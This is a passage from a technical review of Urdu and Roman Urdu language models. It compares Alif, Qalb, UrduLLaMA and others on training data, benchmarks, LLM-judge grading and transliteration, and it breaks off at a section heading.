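Comparing Qalb with Alif comes closest to testing the effect of the amount of Urdu text. Both used the same base model, LoRA settings and learning rates, and Qalb scored about three points higher on Alif's own test set. But Qalb also had more varied text, English in its continued pretraining, a different template and a different set of tuning examples. Training a version of Qalb on a random tenth of its Urdu text, with everything else unchanged, would show the effect of the extra text. Future models could also train on more Urdu text, since Qalb's whole corpus is 9.09 GB, less than half the size of the Urdu portion of FineWeb-2.

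A larger training corpus isn't always better. For example, Qalb sometimes ends a response with an invented signature, which Hassan and colleagues think comes from forum-style pages in its corpus.

When Urdu text is scarce, a model can be trained on pairs of translated sentences instead. Li and colleagues found that training on such pairs raised topic accuracy in the low-resource languages by six points but made translation much worse. Llama 3.1 8B scored 7.5 BLEU when translating from high-resource languages into English after training on the pairs, compared with 25.5 after training on ordinary text. The model often produced the translation and then continued in an unrelated language. In one case, it finished a Chinese sentence and added a passage labelled Marathi.

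The format probably caused this, since every training example was a sentence in one language followed by its label and translation in another, and the model learned to continue with yet another language. Instruction tuning avoids the problem if each pair is written as a translation request and a single response with a clear end. UrduLLaMA 1.0 used its translation pairs in the tuning stage, and Alif's instructions include 10,001 translation tasks, some with the request in Urdu and some in English.

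Li and colleagues also tried adding code to the training text, one token of code for every two of text. This improved topic classification, especially in low-resource languages, but slightly lowered the quality of generated text.

### How much English to keep

The Urdu projects included English at different stages of training, and no one has compared their choices. Alif used no English in continued pretraining, but its tuning examples include 20,400 in English (19%), which Shafique and colleagues added to prevent forgetting. Qalb used 7.1% English in continued pretraining and added none in tuning.

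Alif lost some English knowledge, according to its developers' own figures. It scored 61.8% on the English MMLU, against 68.0% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with the largest drop in the humanities. It scored slightly higher on HellaSwag and two tests of school science. This comparison doesn't measure forgetting cleanly, because Alif started from the base model and never had Meta's instruction tuning, which could account for some of the six-point gap by helping the Instruct model express what it knows. Testing the base model, the version after continued pretraining and the final version on the same questions would show at which stage the loss occurred. Hassan and colleagues tested Qalb only on Urdu tasks and translation, so their results don't show whether 7.1% was enough.

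Other projects have used different amounts of English. When Raj and colleagues trained new tokens for Indian languages, making a tenth of the text English was enough to restore the HellaSwag score. However, they trained only the new embeddings, and forgetting may work differently when the whole model changes. Fanar's developers kept far more English, with Arabic making up only about 45% of their hand-selected text, and their average English score hardly changed.

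The Basque study suggests a form of replay that needs no outside data. Sainz and colleagues had Llama 3.1 Instruct write its own English instructions and responses, and trained the new model on these alongside the Basque text. Because the starting model would have given these responses anyway, training on them pulls the new model back towards its earlier behaviour.

The type of English text matters as well as the amount. Qalb's English text all comes from Wikipedia, which does little to preserve skill at code, mathematics or conversation. A developer who wants to keep those skills should include some of each in the training data.

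The effect of the English share would be simple to test by training three copies of the model, with no English, 7% English and 20% English, and testing each in both languages. With Qalb's 1.84 billion Urdu tokens held fixed, a 20% share needs 460 million English tokens and makes the run 16% longer than the current one. Urdu developers would learn more from this comparison than from another model with a new mixture. The extra English might also raise Urdu scores through cross-lingual transfer.

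### Translated or generated instructions

Urdu has few sets of requests and responses written by people, so developers either translate English sets or ask a stronger model to write new ones in Urdu. Shafique and colleagues argue that translations miss regional knowledge and cultural nuance, and they generated their main set with GPT-4o. Each prompt included four examples that people had prepared and two that the model had generated earlier, and the model wrote 20 new instructions with responses at a time. A program removed any instruction that overlapped too much with an earlier one, as measured by ROUGE. The set covers seven tasks, including reasoning, ethics, question answering and sentiment.

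However, Alif's training mixture also contains 28,910 translated examples, and there is no version of the model without them, so the argument against translation remains untested for Urdu. Testing it would cost little, since a tuning run takes 16 hours and costs \$26, and smaller sets would need shorter runs. Tuning three copies of the same model, one on generated examples, one on translated examples and one on a mixture, with the same number of examples each, would show whether the kind of example matters.

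Generated examples also carry over knowledge from the stronger model, so an improvement may come from GPT-4o's knowledge rather than from better Urdu. Sainz and colleagues avoided commercial models for this reason. They had Llama write the instructions, then translated them into Basque with the Llama model they had already trained on Basque. They chose it over an ordinary translation system because those systems learn from single sentences and often garble longer inputs, for example by translating parts of the code in a programming question.

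The results from Sainz and colleagues are more favourable to translation than those in the Alif paper. Instructions helped whether they were in Basque, English or both, and using both languages gave the most consistent results across benchmarks and human judgements. They also trained a 70-billion-parameter version with Basque text and no Basque instructions, and Basque speakers rated it close to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were strong models at the time. If Urdu works the same way, a developer with a small budget should spend more of it on Urdu text and less on writing instructions. The number of instructions also seems to matter less than one might expect, since Sainz and colleagues generated 4 million in English and got better results with 1 million.

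Riazi-8B's use of translation is reasonable because the steps of a maths solution mean the same in any language. But translating English examples would not produce good ones about Urdu poetry, and GPT-4o may not write reliable ones either.

*Building and Evaluating a High Quality Parallel Corpus* (Tahir, Azam and colleagues, 2026) compares Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and UrduLLaMA 1.1 after tuning both on the same data. The researchers collected 80,749 pairs of English and Urdu sentences from 18 subject areas and turned them into translation requests, with instructions in both languages. After tuning, both models did much better than the untuned Llama, and the paper describes general tuning and Urdu-specific pretraining as having complementary benefits.

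This design is better than most, but UrduLLaMA 1.1 differs from Llama in both the 800 million tokens of text and the 432,000 instructions, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The tuned Llama's scores are also odd, at about 76 to 78 BLEU from Urdu into English but only about 25 in the other direction. A score in the seventies means the output nearly reproduces the reference wording, which usually happens when test sentences closely resemble training sentences. Comparing the two models on a translation test from another source would be more informative.

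### Buraq

Pakistan's government is building a model called Buraq. At a conference in Seoul in October 2026, the IT minister said it would be trained on Urdu and regional languages, and that the state was buying computing capacity to keep Pakistani data in the country (The Express Tribune, *Urdu AI model Buraq to keep data at home*, 2026). The article does not give the model's size, starting model, amount of training text or test scores.

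In December, *Pakistan Says It Has Built Its Own AI Model* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the ministry's 2024–25 yearbook describes a national language model as already developed. The yearbook doesn't give the model's name, size or languages, and it isn't clear whether this is Buraq, an earlier project with the mobile operator Jazz and the university NUST, or something else.

The most useful detail the ministry could publish is whether it is adapting an existing model. Experiments by Longpre and colleagues suggest that training from scratch beats retraining only when a language has many times more text than Urdu has on the open web. Pashto, Sindhi and Balochi have even less. The ministry could add court records, parliamentary debates and schoolbooks that crawlers never reach, and if it released that text, other Urdu projects could train on it too.

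## Testing whether a retrained model improved

Alif and Qalb are versions of Llama 3.1 8B retrained on Urdu, and published tests give conflicting results on whether the retraining made the model better or worse. On a test set from Alif's developers, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 45.7 out of 100, Alif 87.1 and Qalb 90.34. On UrduMMLU, with instructions in English, Llama answered 43.37% of the questions correctly, Qalb 34.82% and Alif 34.55%.

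The table adds the other tests that included Llama and at least one of the two Urdu models. GPT-4o graded the answers in the first four rows. The other rows show the percentage of correct answers, which a program counted.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Alif | Qalb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alif's test set, graded by GPT-4o | 45.7 | 87.1 | 90.34 |
| MGSM maths problems, graded by GPT-4o | 52.1 | 72.2 | not tested |
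| AlpacaEval instructions, graded by GPT-4o | 51.4 | 78.4 | not tested |
| Dolly questions, graded by GPT-4o | 45.3 | 75.9 | not tested |
| MGSM in UrduBench, with written reasoning | 62.8% | 30.4% | 17.6% |
| MATH-500 in UrduBench | 22.4% | 10.6% | 6.0% |
| CommonSenseQA in UrduBench | 52.8% | 51.3% | 38.4% |
| OpenBookQA in UrduBench | 33.8% | 33.4% | 32.2% |
| UrduMMLU, English instructions | 43.37% | 34.55% | 34.82% |
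| UrduMMLU, Urdu instructions | 43.91% | 28.62% | 31.54% |

A difference in Llama versions doesn't explain the contradiction. Tabassum and colleagues ran Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, according to the appendix to UrduMMLU, and the Alif paper uses the same model as its baseline. UrduBench also names this model but cites a report on a cybersecurity variant of Llama, probably by mistake. Two of Alif's developers also worked on UrduBench, so Alif's low maths scores don't come from a rival group.

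### How GPT-4o graded the answers

Alif's test set has about 150 instructions for each of seven tasks, including translation, ethics and text generation. Shafique and colleagues produced it with the same GPT-4o method as their 51,686 main training examples. To grade a model, they gave GPT-4o the instruction, the reference answer and the model's answer. The prompt described both answers as outputs of ChatGPT-like systems and asked for a mark from 1 to 10 for each, based on relevance, correctness, clarity and formatting. The score is

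$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{mark for the model's answer}}{\text{mark for the reference answer}}$$

If the reference gets 9 and the model gets 8, the score is 88.9. Since the lowest mark is 1, even a useless answer scores at least 10. Correctness is only one of the four criteria, so a clear and tidy answer with the wrong content can still score well.

Hassan and colleagues graded Qalb with the same kind of prompt as the Alif paper but reversed the order of the answers, putting Qalb's first and the reference second. Their scores for Llama and Alif match the Alif paper's to the decimal on all seven tasks, so they apparently reused those scores. If GPT-4o tends to favour whichever answer comes first, the change of order raised Qalb's score relative to Alif's. Grading every model in both orders and averaging the results would remove this effect.

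Qalb's lead of 3.24 points over Alif is also small for a test of this size. Suppose the scores within a task have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is a guess because neither paper gives one. With 150 items, the difference between two models on one task would have a standard error of about 2.9 points. Qalb's leads of 1.5 points in sentiment analysis and 2.5 in classification would both be smaller than that, so they could easily be due to chance. A third Urdu model, Lughaat, averaged 90.43 on the four tasks for which Hassan and colleagues had its scores, slightly more than Qalb's 89.95.

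Hassan and colleagues also read the outputs and found that Alif sometimes made up lists of instructions instead of doing what an open-ended prompt asked. Yet GPT-4o had given Alif 90.2 for text generation and Qalb 85.97. They suggest that the generation score may not reflect what users experience. The same doubt should apply to the six tasks on which Qalb scored higher, because GPT-4o graded those too.

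Native speakers agreed with GPT-4o's judgement of Qalb's outputs more than 85% of the time, but they read GPT-4o's reasoning alongside each output, which may have influenced them. A stricter check would have people mark the answers before seeing GPT-4o's judgement, then compare their marks with its own.

### Shared style between training and test data

Alif learned from GPT-4o's answers to the same seven kinds of task that appear in its test, and GPT-4o then graded Alif's test answers by comparing them with other answers GPT-4o had written. Qalb's developers tuned it on the same training examples. Both models could therefore have scored higher by imitating the length, layout and tone of the reference answers, without learning any more Urdu.

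The GPT-4o-graded tests from other sources give a rough idea of how much this matters. Alif led Llama by 41 points on its developers' own test set, but by 31 on Dolly, 27 on AlpacaEval and 20 on MGSM. If the tests are otherwise comparable, the shared material accounts for 11 to 21 points of the lead. Style could also explain part of the remaining lead, since GPT-4o may prefer answers that resemble its own in any test.

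The lead also varied by task in a way that fits this explanation. It was largest in ethics (58 points), where a good answer can take many forms, and smallest in translation (30 points), where the source text determines most of the answer. But Llama may have been weak at the ethics questions. A grader from another company and reference answers written by Urdu speakers would distinguish between these explanations. Shafique and colleagues plan to compare several graders and add measures such as exact match.

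### The same maths problems with two kinds of grading

MGSM provides the clearest comparison, because the Alif paper and UrduBench use the same 250 problems in different translations. In the Alif paper, GPT-4o graded the answers, and Alif led Llama by 20 points. When Shafique and colleagues checked only the final answers for UrduBench, Alif trailed it by 32 points.

Partial credit for wrong answers could explain Alif's high score. If Alif solved 30.4% of the problems in both tests and every correct solution scored 100, its wrong solutions must have averaged about 60 for its overall score to be 72.2. That average is plausible for a grader that rewards clear, relevant Urdu.

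It can't explain Llama's low score. Llama solved 62.8% of the problems in UrduBench. If it had solved the same share in the Alif paper's test and received full marks for those solutions, it would have scored at least 62.8, but GPT-4o gave it 52.1. So Llama either solved a smaller share of the problems in that test or lost marks on correct solutions.

The chat template is a likely cause of Alif's lead over Llama. Shafique and colleagues ran all the models in the Alif paper with the Alpaca template, a plain-text format on which they had tuned Alif. Meta tuned Llama on a different template, so the Alpaca template's English wording might, for example, lead Llama to reply in English and lose marks for using the wrong language. Running Llama again with its own template would show how much of Alif's lead remains.

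UrduMMLU could have the reverse problem, because Tabassum and colleagues ran each downloaded model with the chat template that came with it. If Alif's files specify Llama's template instead of Alpaca's, Alif was at a disadvantage on that benchmark. A template mismatch can't explain Qalb's low score, since Hassan and colleagues tuned Qalb on Llama 3's template.

### Open-ended answers and multiple choice

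The multiple-choice format doesn't seem to explain the contradiction, although a model could improve at writing Urdu and still do badly on multiple-choice exams. Alif and Qalb both did far worse than Llama on MGSM and MATH-500, which require a worked solution rather than a letter. Alif did about as well as Llama on CommonSenseQA, which is multiple choice. The OpenBookQA results don't help settle this because all three models scored close to chance.

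The prompt affects Alif's maths score. With three solved examples, Alif solved 43.6% of the MGSM problems and Llama 54.4%, so the gap shrank from 32 points to 11. Part of Alif's deficit therefore comes from not giving the kind of response the test requires. The same examples lowered Qalb's score from 17.6% to 7.6%. Tabassum and colleagues gave solved examples to four other models but not to Alif or Qalb, so it would be worth repeating UrduMMLU on both with five examples.

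The automatically marked tests do not measure how natural the Urdu sounds. Alif and Qalb may well write better Urdu than Llama while answering fewer questions correctly, so both sets of results could be partly right. Developers would then choose a different model for a writing assistant than for a tutor.

### Formatting failures

Qalb's invalid-output rate on UrduMMLU was zero with English instructions, so unreadable answers can't explain why it scored 8.55 points lower than Llama. Chance can't explain the gap either, because with 26,389 questions it is about 20 standard errors. Alif's invalid-output rate was 0.6%, which is far too low to matter.

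Formatting matters more with Urdu instructions, under which Qalb gave invalid outputs for 11.3% of the questions and Alif for 12.6%. The table shows the remaining gap after excluding invalid outputs.

| Model, Urdu instructions | Accuracy on all questions | Invalid outputs | Accuracy on readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 43.9% | 0% | 43.9% |
| Qalb | 31.5% | 11.3% | 35.6% |
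| Alif | 28.6% | 12.6% | 32.7% |

Unreadable answers account for about four points of the gap between each model and Llama. The remaining gap is eight points for Qalb and eleven for Alif. Unreadable answers also explain why Qalb did worse with Urdu instructions than with English ones, since its accuracy on readable answers was about the same with both.

UrduMMLU asks for the letter of the chosen option and then its full text, so a model might still make a less visible formatting error by writing the letter of one option and the text of another. Such an answer is readable but may not reflect what the model would have chosen. Counting how often the letter and the text disagree would show whether this happens.

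### Lost knowledge

With English instructions, the scores by subject do not fit the explanation that Alif and Qalb lost knowledge from English text while gaining knowledge from Urdu text. If they had, their scores should have fallen mainly in science and held up in subjects that depend on Urdu.

| Subject | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Alif | Qalb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 44.3% | 39.5% | 36.7% |
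| Maths | 44.9% | 36.5% | 33.7% |
| Pakistan studies | 48.0% | 39.9% | 36.7% |
| Islamic studies | 46.8% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Urdu grammar | 46.4% | 26.1% | 32.5% |
| Urdu literature | 28.2% | 20.5% | 27.1% |
| Current and international affairs | 26.8% | 26.3% | 30.9% |

Alif scored below Llama in all 26 subjects and Qalb in 25. Scores fell more in Urdu grammar than in physics for both models, by 20 points for Alif and 14 for Qalb, even though Urdu text should teach grammar. Qalb improved only in current affairs, perhaps because news made up a good part of its training text, but the gain is small enough to be chance.

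A drop across almost every subject suggests that the models lost a general skill, such as reading an exam question closely and comparing the options. But they may never have had that skill, because they started from the base version of Llama. They may have improved on that version and still fallen short of Llama Instruct. Nobody has published UrduMMLU scores for the base version. Testing it with a few solved examples in the prompt, so that it answers in the right format, would show whether retraining helped or harmed.

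Alif's English scores suggest that forgetting is only part of the explanation. Alif trailed Llama by six points on the English MMLU, with gaps of nine points in the humanities, six in science and maths, and about four in the social sciences. After correction for guessing, Alif's score was 14% lower than Llama's. If its corrected score on UrduMMLU had fallen by the same proportion, Alif would have scored about 40.7% with English instructions instead of 34.55%. Forgetting that much would account for about a third of its UrduMMLU deficit.

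The usual English MMLU procedure compares the probabilities that a model gives to the four answer letters, while UrduMMLU makes the model write an answer. A model may know an answer but fail to write it, so running UrduMMLU both ways would show whether Alif lost the knowledge or the ability to express it.

Perplexity would be an easy additional check, especially for Qalb, which has no published English scores. Shafique and colleagues found that Alif had a lower perplexity on an Urdu translation of an English Wikipedia text than on the original, and suggest better adaptation to Urdu as one possible reason. Comparing Alif with Llama on the same text would be more informative, because perplexities in two languages are hard to compare. A higher perplexity than Llama's on the English text would indicate forgetting, and a lower one on the Urdu text would indicate learning.

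### UrduLLaMA 1.1 and Riazi-8B

The evidence for UrduLLaMA 1.1 is better because Tahir and colleagues compared it with the exact model they had started from, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and had native Urdu linguists rate the answers in addition to OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano. Their test set covers 14 culturally specific domains.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 38.8 |
| UrduLLaMA 1.1 Tiny, retrained from it | 61.2 |
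| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 50.7 |
| UrduLLaMA 1.1, retrained from it | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 62.7 |

The linguists gave UrduLLaMA 1.1 an average of 3.51 out of 5 and its starting model 2.61. Their scores and GPT-5 Nano's evaluation both indicate that the model improved, which makes this the strongest evidence of improvement for any of the Urdu models.

The comparison with Llama 3.3 70B is less convincing. UrduLLaMA 1.1 beat the much larger model in 8 of the 14 domains, but Tahir and colleagues' test separates large models from small ones less sharply than UrduMMLU does. Llama 3.3 70B leads Llama 3.1 8B by 12 points on their test and by 25 on UrduMMLU. Retraining also narrowed the gap between the 3B and 8B models from 12 points to about four. The test may partly reward a way of answering that a model of either size can learn from the tuning examples.

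GPT-5 Nano isn't an ideal grader for cultural questions, since it answered only 73% of the Urdu medical questions in U-MIRAGE correctly. How well it grades depends on whether it has a reliable reference answer. UrduMMLU's 30 models don't include UrduLLaMA 1.1, so there is no independent score to compare with the 65.3. The paper's abstract doesn't mention an English test.

Riazi-8B appears to have no published benchmark results in Urdu or English. The natural tests are MGSM and MATH-500 from UrduBench. UrduBench didn't test Qwen3-8B, the starting model, so azherali would need to run both models with the same prompt and reasoning setting.

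MGSM has only 250 problems, and each score in this range has a standard error of about three points. Unless the developer compares the two models problem by problem, an improvement of less than about eight points could be noise. The developer should also check that the translated maths problems in Riazi-8B's training data don't include the test problems, because MGSM comes from a well-known English collection that many training sets use.

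### A checklist

A developer who claims that retraining improved a model's Urdu should report five things.

1. The score of the unmodified starting model on the same questions. If the project started from a base model, the instruction-tuned version belongs in the comparison too, because that is what users would otherwise choose. Each model should run with its own chat template, and the developer should run the baselines again instead of copying scores from another paper.

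2. The score on a native Urdu benchmark that the developers did not make, such as UrduMMLU, with separate figures for science, Urdu grammar and Urdu literature. Before the test, a program should search the training text for the questions, since many of them were already online.

3. The English score before and after retraining. The questions should include general knowledge, maths and code, and the model should write some of the answers rather than only choose between options. A loss of a few points may be acceptable in a model for Urdu speakers, but users should know about it.

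4. Ratings by native speakers who don't know which model wrote which answer and haven't seen an automatic grader's opinion. If raters choose the better of two answers, about 200 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting that they prefer one model 60% of the time. Raters should judge correctness separately from fluency, because a fluent answer can be wrong.

5. The invalid-output rate in each language, with a few of the unreadable answers.

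## Making a model work in Roman Urdu

The published tests of Alif and Qalb use Urdu script, but many people who might use such models type Urdu in Latin letters. A developer can transliterate each message into Urdu script before the model reads it, translate it into English, or fine-tune the model on Roman Urdu. A developer can also convert Urdu-script text into Latin letters, because a model trained mostly on English may need fewer tokens to process the Latin version. Each of these four methods takes extra work, so it is justified only if it gives better results than sending the unchanged message to a strong model.

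### Transliterating into Urdu script

In this route, a transliteration model rewrites the Roman Urdu message in Urdu script, and the language model answers in the same script. If the user can't read Urdu script, another transliteration step turns the reply into Latin letters. The language model needs no retraining.

Butt and colleagues built transliteration models for both directions from m2m100, Meta's multilingual translation model. They trained the models on sentence pairs from Roman-Urdu-Parl, which has 6.37 million, and the Urdu part of Dakshina, which has 10,000 from Wikipedia.

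Butt and colleagues first had to correct a flaw in how earlier work divided Roman-Urdu-Parl into training and test sets. The dataset's makers had added pairs that vary the spelling of frequent words, then drawn the test sentences at random. A test sentence could therefore differ from a training sentence only in the spelling of one word, so a model could score well by memorizing the training sentence. Butt and colleagues kept each Urdu sentence and all its romanizations in the same set. Their test set has 4,500 sentences, 1,500 with a single romanization in the collection and 3,000 with two to ten.

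The main measure is character-level BLEU, which compares short runs of characters in the output with those in a reference. The best model scored 97.4 out of 100 from Roman Urdu into Urdu script and 96.4 in the other direction. Even with scores this high, many messages could contain an error, because every word is a chance for one. If a converter gets 98% of words right and its errors are independent, a 20-word message has a 67% chance of being error-free ($0.98^{20}$). At 95% word accuracy the chance is 36%, and at 90% it is 12%.

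The appendix to the paper also gives ordinary BLEU, which compares runs of one to four words, and this allows a rough estimate of the word error rate. If a share $w$ of the words is wrong and the errors fall at random, a run of $n$ words is right with probability $(1-w)^n$. BLEU is the geometric mean of the four matching rates, so

$$\text{BLEU} \approx \left[(1-w)^{1+2+3+4}\right]^{1/4} = (1-w)^{2.5}$$

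The table applies this formula to the conversion from Roman Urdu into Urdu script.

| System | Test sentences | Character BLEU | Word BLEU | Estimated wrong words | Estimated 20-word messages without an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m2m100 trained on Roman-Urdu-Parl | Roman-Urdu-Parl | 97.4 | 94.9 | 2% | 66% |
| m2m100 trained on Roman-Urdu-Parl | Dakshina | 83.1 | 53.0 | 22% | under 1% |
| m2m100 trained on both | Roman-Urdu-Parl | 97.1 | 94.1 | 2% | 61% |
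| m2m100 trained on both | Dakshina | 91.3 | 75.6 | 11% | 11% |
| GPT-4o Mini, no extra training | Roman-Urdu-Parl | 81.0 | 57.5 | 20% | 1% |
| GPT-4o Mini, no extra training | Dakshina | 92.0 | 75.3 | 11% | 10% |

These estimates are pessimistic. Errors probably cluster in difficult sentences, so more messages are error-free than estimated, and some words counted as wrong differ from the reference only in a space or an alternative spelling. Even so, the model that scored 97.4 on familiar text got about one word in five wrong on Wikipedia text, where Butt and colleagues found that it struggled with proper names. Adding Dakshina to the training data fixed about half of these errors.

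That extra training lowered the model's character BLEU on Roman-Urdu-Parl from 97.3 to 93.7. Butt and colleagues largely prevented this drop by first training the model to fill in hidden words in both scripts, and the score then fell only to 97.1.

GPT-4o Mini did as well as the specially trained model on Dakshina but far worse on Roman-Urdu-Parl. The trained model may have learned the conventions of Roman-Urdu-Parl, and GPT-4o Mini may have seen Dakshina's Urdu Wikipedia sentences in pretraining. The paper's summary table makes the gap on Roman-Urdu-Parl look smaller than it is, because it lists GPT-4o Mini's character score of 81.0 among word scores. The table also includes an older system's score of 84.7, which comes from the flawed split and is probably too high.

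Neither collection tests how well a converter handles real text messages, with their abbreviations and English words. A word like "appointment" could stay in Latin letters or be spelled in Urdu script, and a letter-by-letter rule can't determine which is right. The 2,000 sentences in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Urdu Idioms* would make a useful third test, but GPT-5 drafted the Roman version, so the test might favour OpenAI's models. Related languages have more material. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) offers 1.8 million Hindi pairs and 975,000 Bengali pairs, but a converter trained on the Hindi pairs would write Devanagari.

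Converting the reply back into Latin letters is harder to measure. On the Dakshina dataset, the score for converting Urdu script to Roman Urdu was 71.3 before training on that dataset and 78.5 after. Much of the shortfall probably comes from the reference, which gives one spelling where readers would accept several.

Butt and colleagues did not test whether a language model does better on the converted text. The best evidence that it can is Khullar and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o classified romanized Indian health messages better after converting them into the native script. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (Pant, Newpane and colleagues, 2026) cites another study in which converting comments back to Devanagari helped classifiers. But conversion can help only if the model handles the native script better, and most models in U-MIRAGE, the medical test, did slightly worse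 in Urdu script than in Roman Urdu.

### Translating into English

Translating Roman Urdu into English gives the model text in its strongest language, and it is the easiest approach to set up with an existing service. Hussain, Qasim and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with QLoRA for Offensive Language Detection*, tested this approach on 46,026 Roman Urdu comments, mostly from Facebook, that often mixed in English. Three bilingual annotators had labelled 24,026 of the comments as offensive. The researchers translated all the comments with Google Translate, trained five models on 80% of the translations and tested them on the rest. They trained the three larger models with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that saves memory by storing the frozen weights in 4 bits each.

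| Model | F1 on translated comments |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 91.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 89.66 |
| Llama 2 7B | 88.40 |
| RoBERTa | 85.44 |
| ModernBERT | 83.55 |

Hussain and colleagues caution that the models classify English text derived from Roman Urdu, so the results don't show how well they handle Roman Urdu or code-mixing. The results also don't show that translation helped, because the researchers didn't run the models on the untranslated comments. A model trained on the originals might have scored higher. The researchers describe only a training set and a test set, so they probably chose the best version of each model by its score on the test comments, which would slightly inflate the scores of all five.

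Translation can also remove evidence the classifier needs. *Tum bohat badtameez insaan ho* becomes "You are a very rude person", which keeps the insult, but slang and sarcasm often translate less well. Kara-Isitt and colleagues found that models often labelled an Urdu post and its English translation differently. If the translator misinterprets the Roman Urdu, the language model receives a fluent English sentence with the wrong meaning, and a user who reads only the final answer cannot notice the error.

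### Fine-tuning a classifier on Roman Urdu

Fine-tuning keeps the original message, including its spelling and its English words. *Hate Speech Classification in Roman Urdu* (Zubair, 2025), a master's thesis from Lahore, compared fine-tuning with prompting on 72,771 social media comments from the PURUTT corpus, of which 13,097 are toxic. The thesis used 60% of the comments for LoRA training, 20% for choosing the best version and 20% for testing. The table gives the average of the F1 scores for toxic and harmless comments.

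| Method | Labelled comments used for training or as examples | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, instructions only | none | 0.67 |
| GPT-3.5 with examples in the prompt | 10 for each batch of 100 | 0.86 |
| Multilingual BERT, learning only a few extra prompt tokens | 128 | 0.69 |
| Multilingual BERT with LoRA | about 43,700 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 2B with LoRA | about 43,700 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3 8B with LoRA | about 43,700 | 0.94 |
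| Mistral 7B with LoRA | about 43,700 | 0.94 |

Mistral 7B missed 257 of the 2,582 toxic test comments and wrongly flagged 264 of the 11,973 harmless ones. Its F1 for toxic comments alone was about 0.90. Training took three to seven hours per model on one A100 chip, which would cost \$5 to \$11 at the price the Alif project paid.

Zubair reports that LoRA raised Mistral's F1 from 0.56 to 0.94 and Llama's from 0.21 to 0.94, but the "before" scores are weak evidence of what the models could do without tuning. The thesis describes no prompt for that step, and it includes multilingual BERT, which can't follow instructions, so the untuned models probably produced labels through an untrained output layer. BERT's accuracy was 17.8%, almost exactly what it would get by labeling every comment toxic. A fairer baseline is the 86.35% F1 that the corpus's creators reported in 2021 for a combination of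 older models, although they may have averaged it differently.

The result for GPT-3.5 with examples is probably too high. According to the thesis's outline of the procedure, the ten examples came from the same batch of 100 comments that the model then classified. A typical batch has about 18 toxic comments, and the prompt already contained the answers to five of them. The scores for Falcon 7B are also unreliable, because its error counts are identical to those of a DeepSeek model, yet its F1 is 0.918 and the DeepSeek model's is 0.747.

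Comparing the F1 of 0.94 here with the 91.45 that Hussain and colleagues obtained with translation doesn't show which route is better, because the comments are different and about half of theirs are offensive, compared with 18% in PURUTT. PURUTT would allow a proper comparison because it has every comment in both Roman Urdu and Urdu script, although Zubair used only the Roman version. Someone with access to it could train three copies of Mistral 7B, one each on the Roman comments, the Urdu-script comments and English translations, then test them on the same 14,555 comments. If one of two copies was right and the other wrong on 4% of the comments, the standard error of their difference in accuracy would be about 0.17 points, small enough to detect a gap of half a point.

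### Teaching a model to write in Latin letters

Unlike a classifier, which only has to choose a label, an assistant has to write Roman Urdu. No controlled study has trained a general assistant on Roman Urdu. The closest evidence is for Romanized Nepali, which also has no standard spelling and often includes English words. Nepali is related to Urdu, though less closely than Hindi is.

In April 2026, Rimal and Rimal, in *Benchmarking Linguistic Adaptation in Comparable-Sized LLMs*, fine-tuned three models on 9,000 instruction-response pairs and tested them on 1,000 others. They took the pairs from a Nepali translation of Alpaca, an English instruction set, and used a program to convert the Devanagari to Latin letters. Half of the instructions were in English, but all the responses were in Romanized Nepali. In November, Pant and colleagues used nearly the same method on smaller models, training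 each one three times with different random seeds. The table gives chrF++, a version of ChrF that also counts matching words. The November scores after tuning are averages over the three runs.

| Study | Model | chrF++ before | chrF++ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2 | 27.0 |
| April | Qwen3 8B | 13.1 | 27.5 |
| April | Mistral 7B | 5.0 | 24.0 |
| November | Llama 3.1 8B | 9.9 | 31.2 |
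| November | Qwen2.5 3B | 13.7 | 30.6 |
| November | Llama 3.2 3B | 12.5 | 30.5 |
| November | Gemma 2 2B | 10.1 | 29.0 |

Before tuning, the models mostly did not write Romanized Nepali. On ten questions that Rimal and Rimal checked by hand, Llama gave no response to six, Mistral returned an empty line for five and wrote off-topic English for the others, and Qwen answered only in English or Devanagari. Pant and colleagues found that 54% to 92% of the small models' responses looked like English before tuning, and at most 0.2% did afterward.

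The untuned models were base models that had not been told to answer in Romanized Nepali, so the gain in chrF++ reflects both a change of language and any improvement in the answers. Rimal and Rimal concluded that weaker starting models have more room to improve, but Pant and colleagues found that the ranking by improvement depended on the prompt. Qwen2.5 3B gained the least of their four models with one prompt and the most with another.

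The tokenizer did not explain the results either. Rimal and Rimal attributed Llama's poor initial results to a tokenizer that splits Romanized Nepali into too many pieces. But Pant and colleagues found that Llama's tokenizer used 2.94 tokens per word, fewer than Qwen's 3.00 or Mistral's 3.30. Gemma's used the fewest, 2.72, yet Gemma scored lowest after tuning.

Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.7 points higher than the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, about as much as a single model's score varied between random seeds. A model with 2 or 3 billion parameters can be tuned on one 16 GB GPU, so a developer could run this experiment for Urdu cheaply.

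A chrF++ score near 30 doesn't show that an answer is correct or pleasant to read, because good answers to an open question can share few words with the reference. Neither study had native speakers rate a large sample. Rimal and Rimal's ten questions are too few to rank the models, although the tuned Mistral made two serious errors on them.

Spelling is the main obstacle to applying this method to Urdu. Pant and colleagues used a fixed scheme that writes "Nepal" as *nepala* and spells the words for "also" and "water" both as *pani*. In a sample of ordinary Nepali, 13.8% of the words had such merged spellings. A model trained on this text learns a romanization that few people use, and learning it raises the model's test scores. A fixed scheme would be worse for Urdu, because the script leaves out most short vowels and the romanized text would lack them too.

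The Urdu-to-Roman model from Butt and colleagues could supply the missing vowels. A developer could run it on an existing set of Urdu instructions, such as the one released with Alif, and generate several spellings of each common word so that the language model learns to read them all. Native speakers should correct a sample of the output, because the converter performed much worse on Wikipedia text and the language model would learn its errors.

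### Romanizing on purpose

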